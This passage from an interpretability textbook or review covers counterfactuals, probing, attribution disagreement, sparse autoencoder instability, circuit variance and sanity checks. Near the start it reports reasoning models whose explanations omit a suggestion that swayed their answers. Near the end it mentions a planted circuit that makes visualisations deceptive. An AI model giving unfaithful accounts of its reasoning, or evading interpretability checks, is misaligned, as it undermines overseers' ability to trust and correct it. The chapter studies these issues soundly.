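An analyst who can't see inside a network can still intervene on its input. Pasting the copyright tag onto the photograph of a Ferrari was an experiment of this kind. A counterfactual explanation asks for the smallest change that alters a decision:

x* = the input closest to x that leads to a different decision

Suppose a bank used the small network to assess loans and approved applications with y of at least 0.5. It would refuse an applicant at (0.6, 0.5), where y = 0.2. The smallest change that leads to approval, measured by straight-line distance, raises both inputs by 0.075. Raising either input alone by 0.15 is also enough. Lowering x2 by 0.45 works too, because h2 then switches on. So the bank could tell the applicant that x2 is too low or that it is too high, and both would be true. Such an explanation gives one way to change the outcome, but there may be others.

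For image classifiers, an unrestricted search often finds a change too faint for people to see. Analysts therefore restrict the search to realistic images but, as in feature visualisation, this can hide what the network responds to.

Changing a language model's prompt can reveal influences that the model's own explanation leaves out. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models accounts of moral conflicts, sometimes with a suggestion that the account's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent, but the researchers found an explicit mention of it in only 113 of 500 responses. Gemma-4-E4B-it's accuracy fell from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent, and they found only four mentions.

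To locate the influence, Im and colleagues kept each response fixed and compared next-token probabilities throughout it with and without the suggestion. Activation patching then showed that much of the effect passed through the wording of the question and filler tokens such as spaces and punctuation, where few people would have thought to look.

### Causes and correlates

Advocates argue that only interventions can separate what a network uses from what merely accompanies its behaviour. They mainly criticise probing, in which an analyst trains a small classifier to read a property from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, using three hidden units. One unit holds x + y, one holds x + y + z and one holds z, but only the unit with the full sum is connected to the output. A probe can read x + y and z perfectly from the other two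 units, but setting those units to any value leaves the output unchanged.

The same gap appears in trained networks. Nearly every location that Geiger and colleagues probed in the BERT model contained information about how the objects of the two sentences relate, but interchange interventions showed that only a few of these locations used it.

The argument is also strong against dataset examples, which show what occurs together with a high activation, but it is weaker against attribution. Geiger and colleagues accept that integrated gradients measures a causal quantity, the average effect of small changes along a path, but object that one score per component gives too little information about what the component does.

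One example is a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2 in two stages. One hidden unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2, and integrated gradients gives each a score of 7. Swapping in activations from another input can tell the two units apart. If that input is (1, 1, 5, 2), replacing the first unit's value lowers the output from 14 to 9, while replacing the second unit's value leaves it at 14.

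## Whether two analysts would get the same explanation

A colleague who repeats the swap just described, but takes the new values from (3, 4, 1, 1), will find the reverse and conclude that the second unit is the one that matters. The two analysts disagree because they chose different counterfactual inputs, and neither has made a mistake.

Analysts can disagree because they interpret the same output differently, or because their settings or chance gave them different outputs. Recording the random seed makes a result repeatable, but a finding that appears with only one seed may depend more on the seed than on the network.

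### Four pathologists looking at the same images

Gustav and colleagues measured how far people agree about what tissue images show. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, independently assigned each image to one of nine types of colorectal tissue or marked it as uncertain. Some images were real scans, and others came from class visualisation or activation atlases.

One of their measures of agreement was Fleiss' kappa:

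κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that chose the same label, averaged over all images. Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the raters used each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa was 0.75 for the scans and 0.31 for the class visualisations. If all nine labels were equally common, these values would mean that two pathologists agreed on about 78 per cent of the scans but only 39 per cent of the visualisations. The pathologists still recognised fat, lymphocytes and tumour fairly consistently in the visualisations, but they often disagreed about smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumours, which both contain elongated cells and take up the same stain.

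Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement but not for labels that are hard to tell apart, was 0.58 for atlases of the same nine tissues. For atlases of cancers it ranged from 0.11 to 0.82, but those two figures come from different tasks. The 0.82 is for an atlas of five cancer types, with colon and rectal adenocarcinoma counted as one. When the researchers counted them separately, kappa fell to 0.59. The 0.11 is for an atlas of eleven cancer types, all counted separately, and merging the adenocarcinomas raised it to 0.37.

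Gustav and colleagues conclude that some of the ambiguity comes from the tissue, because the pathologists also agreed less about real images when the labels were finer. This is convincing for colon and rectal cancer, which look very similar under a microscope. But ambiguity in the tissue can't explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31, because the pathologists and tissue types were the same in both cases. That fall must come from the generated images or the pathologists' unfamiliarity with them.

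The study covers only differences in how the four pathologists interpreted the same pictures. Gustav and colleagues leave varying the starting images and optimisation settings to future work. A small change in the penalty can change what a visualisation shows, as it did for the small network, so analysts who each generated their own images would probably agree less than these four did.

### Attribution methods that conflict

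Attribution scores are numbers, which leaves less room for interpretation, but two analysts who use different methods can still get different explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought that raw scores from different methods could not be compared. They counted two explanations as disagreeing when the top features, their order or their signs differed. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

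The researchers based their measures on these complaints. Feature agreement is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. For the small network at (1, 0.25), integrated gradients gave scores of 1.4 and −0.4, while layer-wise relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0 gave 0.9 and 0.1. With k = 2, feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1, but sign agreement is 0.5.

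Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. Four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The other two are KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

On a network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, so they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. For images, agreement depended heavily on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, but 0.001 between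 integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The researchers used enough samples for the scores to settle, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict between two explanation methods is informative only if the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of altering inputs and a definition of the value of each combination of features. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. An analyst who finds a conflict should first check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

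Attribution is quite reproducible in the sense that two analysts who apply integrated gradients to the same network and input, with the same baseline, get the same scores. But these scores are calculated from the average slope along a straight line between the baseline and the input, which is not what someone is asking for when they want to know why the model refused a loan. That person still has to choose between methods that are all presented as answering their question.

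Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of the same prediction. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0 per cent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence about the model being explained, and choosing by intuition favours what the analyst already believed.

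The paper also reports that 86 per cent of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve conflicts between explanations. This figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work. Seven had a personal rule, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

With sparse autoencoders, two analysts can make all the same choices and still get different features, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

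They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. That is generous, but unrelated directions in a large layer are nearly always close to a right angle.

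Autoencoders trained with different random seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features when the dictionary had 131,000 entries. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, they shared 42 per cent with about 33,000 entries. Even across nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a Pythia dictionary had no match in any of the other dictionaries. Larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Standard ReLU autoencoders were more consistent than TopK autoencoders.

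Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These results look much better than 30 per cent, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions.

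Their main argument is that the unstable features matter little. They removed some stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more. This shows that unstable features have little effect on average. But a feature active on fewer than two tokens in a thousand could still be important in the rare texts where it appears, and removing it would hardly change an average over ordinary text.

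The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane without sharing a direction. For example, one might use north and east while the other uses north-east and north-west. With more dimensions, the directions can differ enough to fall below the 0.7 threshold.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, while those inside it had a match in only about a quarter of runs. The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but the researchers accept that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. If they are right, two analysts could agree on the region but have no way to tell which directions in it are the features.

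An analyst's choice of settings can affect which features they find more than the random seed does. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M at each of three sparsity levels. With 64 features active at a time, 64 per cent of all features had a match in both other runs. This fell to 56 per cent with 128 active and 3.4 per cent with 256. With 256, most features were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent had a match in both other runs.

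An analyst with a single dictionary can still estimate which of its features would reappear in another run. Lim and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to six statistics from one run, such as how often a feature is active and how close its nearest neighbours in the dictionary are. Given one stable and one unstable feature at random, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's neighbours were. Features with close neighbours reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be the ones found in every run.

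Each of the three studies trained its autoencoders on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Two analysts working independently would usually also choose different data, so they could expect less agreement than in these studies.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionary size raises a different problem, which averaging over more runs can't remove. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two effects besides feature splitting. The researchers trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on GPT-2 small and moved entries from larger ones into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information it already had, so the researchers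 had to replace the smaller dictionary's corresponding entries with them.

The second effect is that features can merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six entries, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This lowers the sparsity penalty, although the combined entries add no new information. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a dictionary, an entry for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

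They conclude that the choice of size is subjective and recommend trying several for the task at hand. If one analyst finds "blue" and "square" and another finds "blue square", both have described the network correctly, so it makes little sense to ask which found its true features.

### Who names a feature

Two analysts who have the same feature still have to agree on its name. People have usually named the units in image models, and the pathology study shows how far even experts can differ. A language model usually names dictionary entries, though in the study by Leask and colleagues people then summarised the model's explanations.

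Paulo and Belrose scored a model's descriptions of features by how well they separated passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. In one matched pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.75, the model described both features as percentage signs, in different words, and the descriptions scored 0.95 and 0.97. An unmatched feature can also get a high-scoring description. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The nearest feature in the other dictionary had a vague description about single characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56. An analyst with only the second dictionary might never learn that the country-name feature existed.

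A plausible name is weak evidence that another analyst would find the same feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features reappeared across seeds, but their automatically generated names could still score highly.

A feature's description carries some information about its stability, at least in a trained model. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88 per cent accuracy.

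Using a model removes differences between individual readers, but somebody still chooses the model, its instructions and the passages it sees. In the pathology study, Gustav and colleagues also labelled the tissue atlas automatically by calculating which class each cell's activations supported most. These labels agreed with the pathologists' about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other. This procedure gives every analyst the same name, but it can only choose from a list that somebody drew up in advance.

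### Circuits from different samples and settings

Two analysts might agree more closely when they use interventions, since setting a value and running the network involves neither chance nor interpretation. *PhysSAE* (2026) offers some support for this. In networks trained to solve physical equations, autoencoder features from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the study's measure of how concentrated causal effects are was stable across separately trained networks.

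The difficulty comes when analysts combine many interventions into a circuit. Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like an average from a survey. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

Researchers drew 100 samples with replacement from the same set of prompts and used each sample to search for a circuit. Across three language models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. For circuits of equal size, about 72 per cent of the edges in one would also be in the other. The overlap was 0.790 with new prompts of the same kind and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Resampling the same prompts may have given the least stable circuits because a sample drawn with replacement leaves out more than a third of the original prompts and repeats others.

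Part of the variation comes from the network. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge often had a standard deviation across prompts close to half its average. The gradient-based estimates that analysts use to save time were noisier, with standard deviations often larger than the average. An algorithm then keeps or drops each edge based on its score, so a small shift in a borderline score can change the circuit.

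Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the task of continuing a range of years, Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, and compared each circuit with the median one. The lowest overlap was 0.086, between circuits of 10 and 28 edges that had only three in common. Circuits of such different sizes could not have overlapped by more than 0.36, but 0.086 is still very low. Even so, the circuits were about equally good, each giving a different answer from the full model on roughly a fifth of the prompts.

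On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap between circuits was 0.071, with a single shared edge, but those circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. The difference between two circuits matters less when neither explains the behaviour. Circuits can also overlap substantially and still explain the behaviour poorly. On the subject–verb agreement task, the overlap never fell below 0.53, yet the circuits failed on about three quarters of the prompts.

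Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report the overlap between circuits found from resampled data, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. All three of their own averages are below 0.8.

Some of this variation is avoidable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to EAP-IG, the variant of attribution patching that averages gradients while the input changes in small steps. EAP-IG gives every step the same weight. Their own method, CEAP, weights each step by how far the activation moves during it:

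EAP-IG: Σₖ gₖ · (a_K − a₀)/K

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here gₖ is the gradient at step k, aₖ is the activation at that step, and K is the number of steps.

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 as t², while t goes from 0 to 1, and the output is ReLU(a − 0.25). The output rises by 0.75. Its gradient is 0 for the first half of the steps and 1 for the second, so with many small steps EAP-IG gives 0.5. The activation covers three quarters of its range in the second half, so CEAP gives the correct 0.75. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits CEAP found on different samples overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found.

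Some variation would remain even with a better estimate, because a model may handle differently worded prompts in different ways. Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing fairly harmless, but they didn't paraphrase the prompts for this task, and they averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit. Two analysts who write their own prompts for the same behaviour may therefore be studying different mechanisms without knowing it.

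### Different circuits with the same function

A low overlap is a serious problem only if the circuits do different things. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. They generated three datasets for each condition and ran the ACDC algorithm on each.

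Even within one frequency band, the average overlap was 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. But the circuits were functionally interchangeable. A circuit was 99.0 to 101.7 per cent as accurate on data from another draw in the same band as it was on its own data.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less. To test whether this was because the model processes rare and common words differently, the researchers started with the universal core, the edges shared by all five conditions, and added edges found in only one. Specialised edges would have helped mainly with the words on which the algorithm had found them, but these helped with words from other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit.

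The test can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and chose six that used different components for each rule. For these models, the test found differences in both structure and function.

The circuits aren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on common words, while those from the two more common bands scored 72 per cent on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. The same pattern didn't appear when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement. They don't rule out specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

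They also found that a circuit's measured accuracy depends on how researchers test it. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only three of these connections. An edge-level test keeps those three and replaces the other 47. A source-level test, the more common kind, keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit. For the edges shared by all five conditions, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test and 0.51 to 0.99 in the source-level test. The difference grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. An analyst using the source-level test could therefore consider a very incomplete circuit nearly perfect, and would miss most of the differences between two circuits with the same heads.

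The study only partly answers Méloux and colleagues. In models above 70 million parameters, its circuits kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44 per cent of prompts, on average, so we cannot assume that they are interchangeable too. Different algorithms may explain part of the gap. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits the same size as ACDC's, the EAP-IG circuits were much less accurate in every model.

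An analyst who finds an accurate circuit can claim that its edges are enough for the behaviour, but not that it is the only such circuit, because another run would keep different edges that may also be enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

### Where human choice enters

Chance is the easier source of disagreement to handle, because an analyst can measure it by repeating a run with new seeds or samples. Repeating a run doesn't average out the effects of the choices below, and another analyst can follow those choices only if the first one reports them.

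| Family | Choices that change the output | Judgement needed to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | target, layer, penalty or prior; for atlases, also the dataset and grid | putting the picture into words |
| Decomposition of a prediction | method, baseline, what counts as one feature, which output to explain | deciding which of several conflicting explanations to rely on |
| Decomposition of activations | training data, dictionary size, number of active entries | naming the features, or choosing the model, instructions and examples that produce the names |
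| Decomposition of weights | training data, penalties, how strictly the parts must withstand removal | naming the parts |
| Causal intervention | behaviour, prompts, counterfactual inputs, output measure, threshold, edge-level or source-level test | saying what each component does, and whether two different circuits count as the same explanation |

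## Whether visualisations and decompositions predict what the network does

Two analysts who share a random seed, a dictionary and a set of labels will get the same explanation even if it is wrong. To test the explanation, one person can use it to predict how the network will behave on inputs that were not used to produce it. A second person predicts the network's behaviour on the same inputs without the explanation, and the difference between their scores measures how much the explanation helps. The comparison is needed because people can often guess what an image classifier will do just from their knowledge of photographs.

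### Guessing which part of a photograph matters

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated a unit, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a plain square. They placed the square where it made the activation lowest in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

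Each group of 50 crowd workers saw a different kind of reference image for the unit, nine at a time, except for one group that saw none. Two of the researchers also took the test.

| Reference images | Crowd workers correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| strongest dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| a mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| dataset examples, blurred except for the key square | 66% | 70% |
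| none | 60% | 62% |

Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The optimised images improved the crowd workers' predictions by 7 percentage points, and ordinary photographs improved them just as much. Two rules that use no information about the unit came close to the accuracy workers reached with these images. Choosing the copy whose square hid less of the main object was right 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area.

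This result counts against the main argument for optimised images. If they isolated the cause of a response, people who had seen them should have been better at identifying which square mattered than people who had seen only photographs, but no such advantage appeared. The figures are averages, though, and a few units were easy to predict. A square of fixed size also can't cover every feature precisely, which limits how well anyone could do.

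Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people find the units of larger networks easier to predict. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, which ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. Some had been trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The task was easier this time. Participants saw examples of what activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two other photographs, one from each extreme, activated it more strongly.

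People shown dataset examples were right about 80 per cent of the time for all the models. Optimised images helped less in every model tested with both, and neither more parameters nor more training images made units easier to predict. The researchers made the task slightly harder for two of the models by using photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very strongest. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with dataset examples also dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise the images that produce a unit's most extreme responses, but had little idea of how it responds to other images.

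### What a maximum leaves out

A network might process an optimised image differently from a photograph, which would make the image a poor guide to what the network does. *Don't trust your eyes* tested this on the output units of InceptionV1. For each class, the paper compared the activations caused by an optimised image, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs of the same class. It scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

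The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A similarity of 0 means that the activations for a visualisation of "cat" resembled those for a photograph of a cat no more than the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. The mismatch in the earliest layers matters little, since an image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object, but it continued into middle layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. The test covers only one visualisation method, and newer methods that stay closer to natural images might do better.

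*Don't trust your eyes* also proves a limit on prediction that better images cannot remove. Suppose an analyst knows a unit's lowest and highest activations and which inputs produce them. Always predicting the midpoint gives an error of at most half the range. No other method based on the extremes can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even trained ones. For any method and any pair of extremes, there is a unit with those extremes for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

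Take two units that respond to the brightness x of a picture, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

f(x) = x²⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰

f and g are both 0 for black and 1 for white, so their visualisations are identical. But for a mid-grey picture, f is about 0.000001 and g about 0.999999. From the extremes alone, the analyst can't tell whether grey switches the unit off or fully on. The analyst can predict the response safely only with strong prior knowledge, for example that the activation changes linearly with a single input.

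The theorem concerns guarantees, and doesn't show that visualisations are useless for the units that training produces. In the experiments above, people using them predicted better than chance. Analysts can also look at inputs that produce intermediate activations, as in the study of curve detectors. Deliberate deception is harder to guard against. Adding a small circuit to InceptionV1 made the visualisations of its output units show arbitrary pictures, while its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

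### Units that respond to an absence

The input that maximises a unit is also misleading when some other feature switches the unit off, because that feature is absent from it. In the small network from the first section, h2 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) has its maximum at (1,0). A visualisation of this input shows only x1, although the weight on x2 is twice as large in magnitude. Every attribution method that uses (0,0) as its baseline also gives x2 a score of zero here, because x2 is zero in this input.

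In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) called this an encoded absence and tested how much it matters in three image classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG-19, the patches that activated the unit least lowered its average activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it only to 2.68. In ResNet-50, the activation fell from 0.18 to 0.03, compared with 0.16 for random patches. The effect was much weaker in a vision transformer. The researchers also found several units that each responded to one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed.

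Overlooking a network's response to a missing feature can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a colourful patch. To stop the model from using the patch, they applied a standard remedy, penalising the model whenever the patch received a high attribution score for "benign". The model's average accuracy on new photographs without patches was 77 per cent, so the remedy seemed to have worked. But the model recognised only 17 per cent of malignant lesions when patches were added to them, compared with 88 per cent without patches. It had largely stopped treating the patch as evidence for "benign" but still treated a missing patch as evidence for "malignant".

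The researchers also penalised the patch's score for "malignant". Accuracy without patches rose to 81 per cent, as high as for a model trained without the bias. The model recognised 43 per cent of the malignant lesions with patches, which is better than 17 per cent but far below 88 per cent.

Analysts can find such absences by minimising a unit's activation before ReLU is applied, as well as maximising it. For h2, the minimum of x1 − 2·x2 is at (0,1), which reveals x2. With attribution, analysts can explain the same output on inputs from other classes, where the suppressing feature is present. Both families of methods can therefore detect these absences, but people don't usually apply them in these ways.

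Defenders of feature visualisation can also say that it was never meant to settle questions by itself. *Don't trust your eyes* recommends it for exploration rather than confirmation, and always with other methods. The curve detector study used it this way. A source of hypotheses can be useful even if many of them are wrong. But dataset examples also suggest hypotheses, and they did at least as well as optimised images in both prediction experiments. The case for optimising images is therefore strongest where the dataset examples have nothing obvious in common, as with the feature for diagonal strokes in Stable Diffusion.

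### Heat maps and random weights

A heat map that explains a network should change when researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues made this a standard check in 2018, and *Don't trust your eyes* notes that many attribution methods have failed simple checks like this.

Earlier work by Sixt and others found that certain rules for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the same heat map even when the last layer had been randomised. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) builds on this work. The heat map stays the same because these rules pass on only positive shares of relevance, and multiplying many tables of positive shares makes the result depend less and less on where the relevance started.

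Suppose every layer has two units. Unit A passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30 per cent to the second, while unit B passes on 40 and 60 per cent. If all the relevance starts at A, the first unit one layer down receives 70 per cent of it. If it all starts at B, that unit receives 40 per cent. After five layers with the same shares, the first unit has 57.2 per cent if the relevance started at A and 57.0 per cent if it started at B. If A and B stand for "cat" and "dog", the heat maps for the two classes are almost identical, and neither can help predict which class the network will choose. Such maps can still look convincing because they follow the edges and shapes in the picture.

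Mixing rules reduces the problem, because the map changes with the class if the basic rule handles the last, fully connected layers. According to Sixt and Landgraf, however, the map still hardly depends on the weights of the later convolutional layers, and the class affects it only through a coarse grid laid over an otherwise fixed pattern. They also repeated a study by Arras and colleagues, who had reported no such fault in a network that answers questions about pictures. With the αβ-rule (α = 1, β = 0), the maps for the right answer, a wrong answer and a different question looked the same.

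### The free choice in deep Taylor decomposition

Defenders of LRP had cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP's scores. Sixt and Landgraf object that the theory leaves the choice of root, the point where a unit switches off, almost entirely to the user.

The small network shows how much depends on this choice. At the input (1, 0.25), the relevance of h1 is 0.5, and any point on the line x1 + x2 = 1 can serve as its root:

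| Root | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

All three rows add up correctly, but they support opposite conclusions about which input mattered.

Sixt and Landgraf distinguish two cases in deeper networks. If the root stays the same when the input changes slightly, the scores equal the gradient multiplied by the distance from the input to the root. This is close to gradient times input, whose noise the theory was supposed to overcome. If the root moves with the input, the scores also depend on how it moves, and a suitable choice of that movement can justify any explanation.

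They also found that the usual roots break one of the theory's conditions. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only while the network's slopes stay the same, so the root must lie in the same linear region as the input. In a small, random three-layer network, none of the four rules they tried met this condition for every input. Some roots even gave the same output as the original input, so comparing the two could not explain anything. Although the network was untrained, this counterexample refutes a general guarantee.

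Some LRP scores may still be correct, but the analysis shows that support for a rule has to come from tests such as removing the most relevant pixels, because the derivation can't supply it.

### What a complete score leaves open

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have firmer foundations, but their scores can still fail to answer a practical question, such as what would happen if an input changed slightly. Take two models with a single input and a baseline of 0:

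f(x) = x and g(x) = 2·x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

The models f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1. Any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x a little further raises f and lowers g, so the score doesn't indicate which way the output will move.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can do no better than random guessing on some questions of this kind. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, gives the right answer here, with slopes of 1 for f and −2 for g.

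Like the theorem about extremes, this result rules out a guarantee but doesn't imply that the scores mislead in most real cases. It matters only if someone uses the scores to predict the effect of a change, and they can find the effect of a small change by running the model on the changed input.

### Dictionaries and their random controls

An analyst can use a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and the labels for the entries that produce it, to predict what the network does. The reconstruction is never perfect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B that used 160 active entries per token and explained 85 per cent of the variance of the activations. The other 15 per cent has no labels, although the network may depend on it. Adversarial parameter decomposition largely avoids such a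 remainder because its parts add up to almost exactly the original weights.

Korznikov and colleagues also showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs they tested explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and it found nearly every feature when all were equally common. The failure is therefore not inevitable, but nobody could have detected it from the reconstruction error.

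Labels are tested differently, by having a language model use a label to predict where an entry will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

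Labels can therefore correctly predict when entries are active in a network that has learned nothing. One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text already consists of many distinct elements, each of them rare, and a random network preserves this structure. They also found a difference that the label scores did not capture. In the trained models, entries in later layers depended less on particular tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This difference supports the view that autoencoders find learned features in trained networks.

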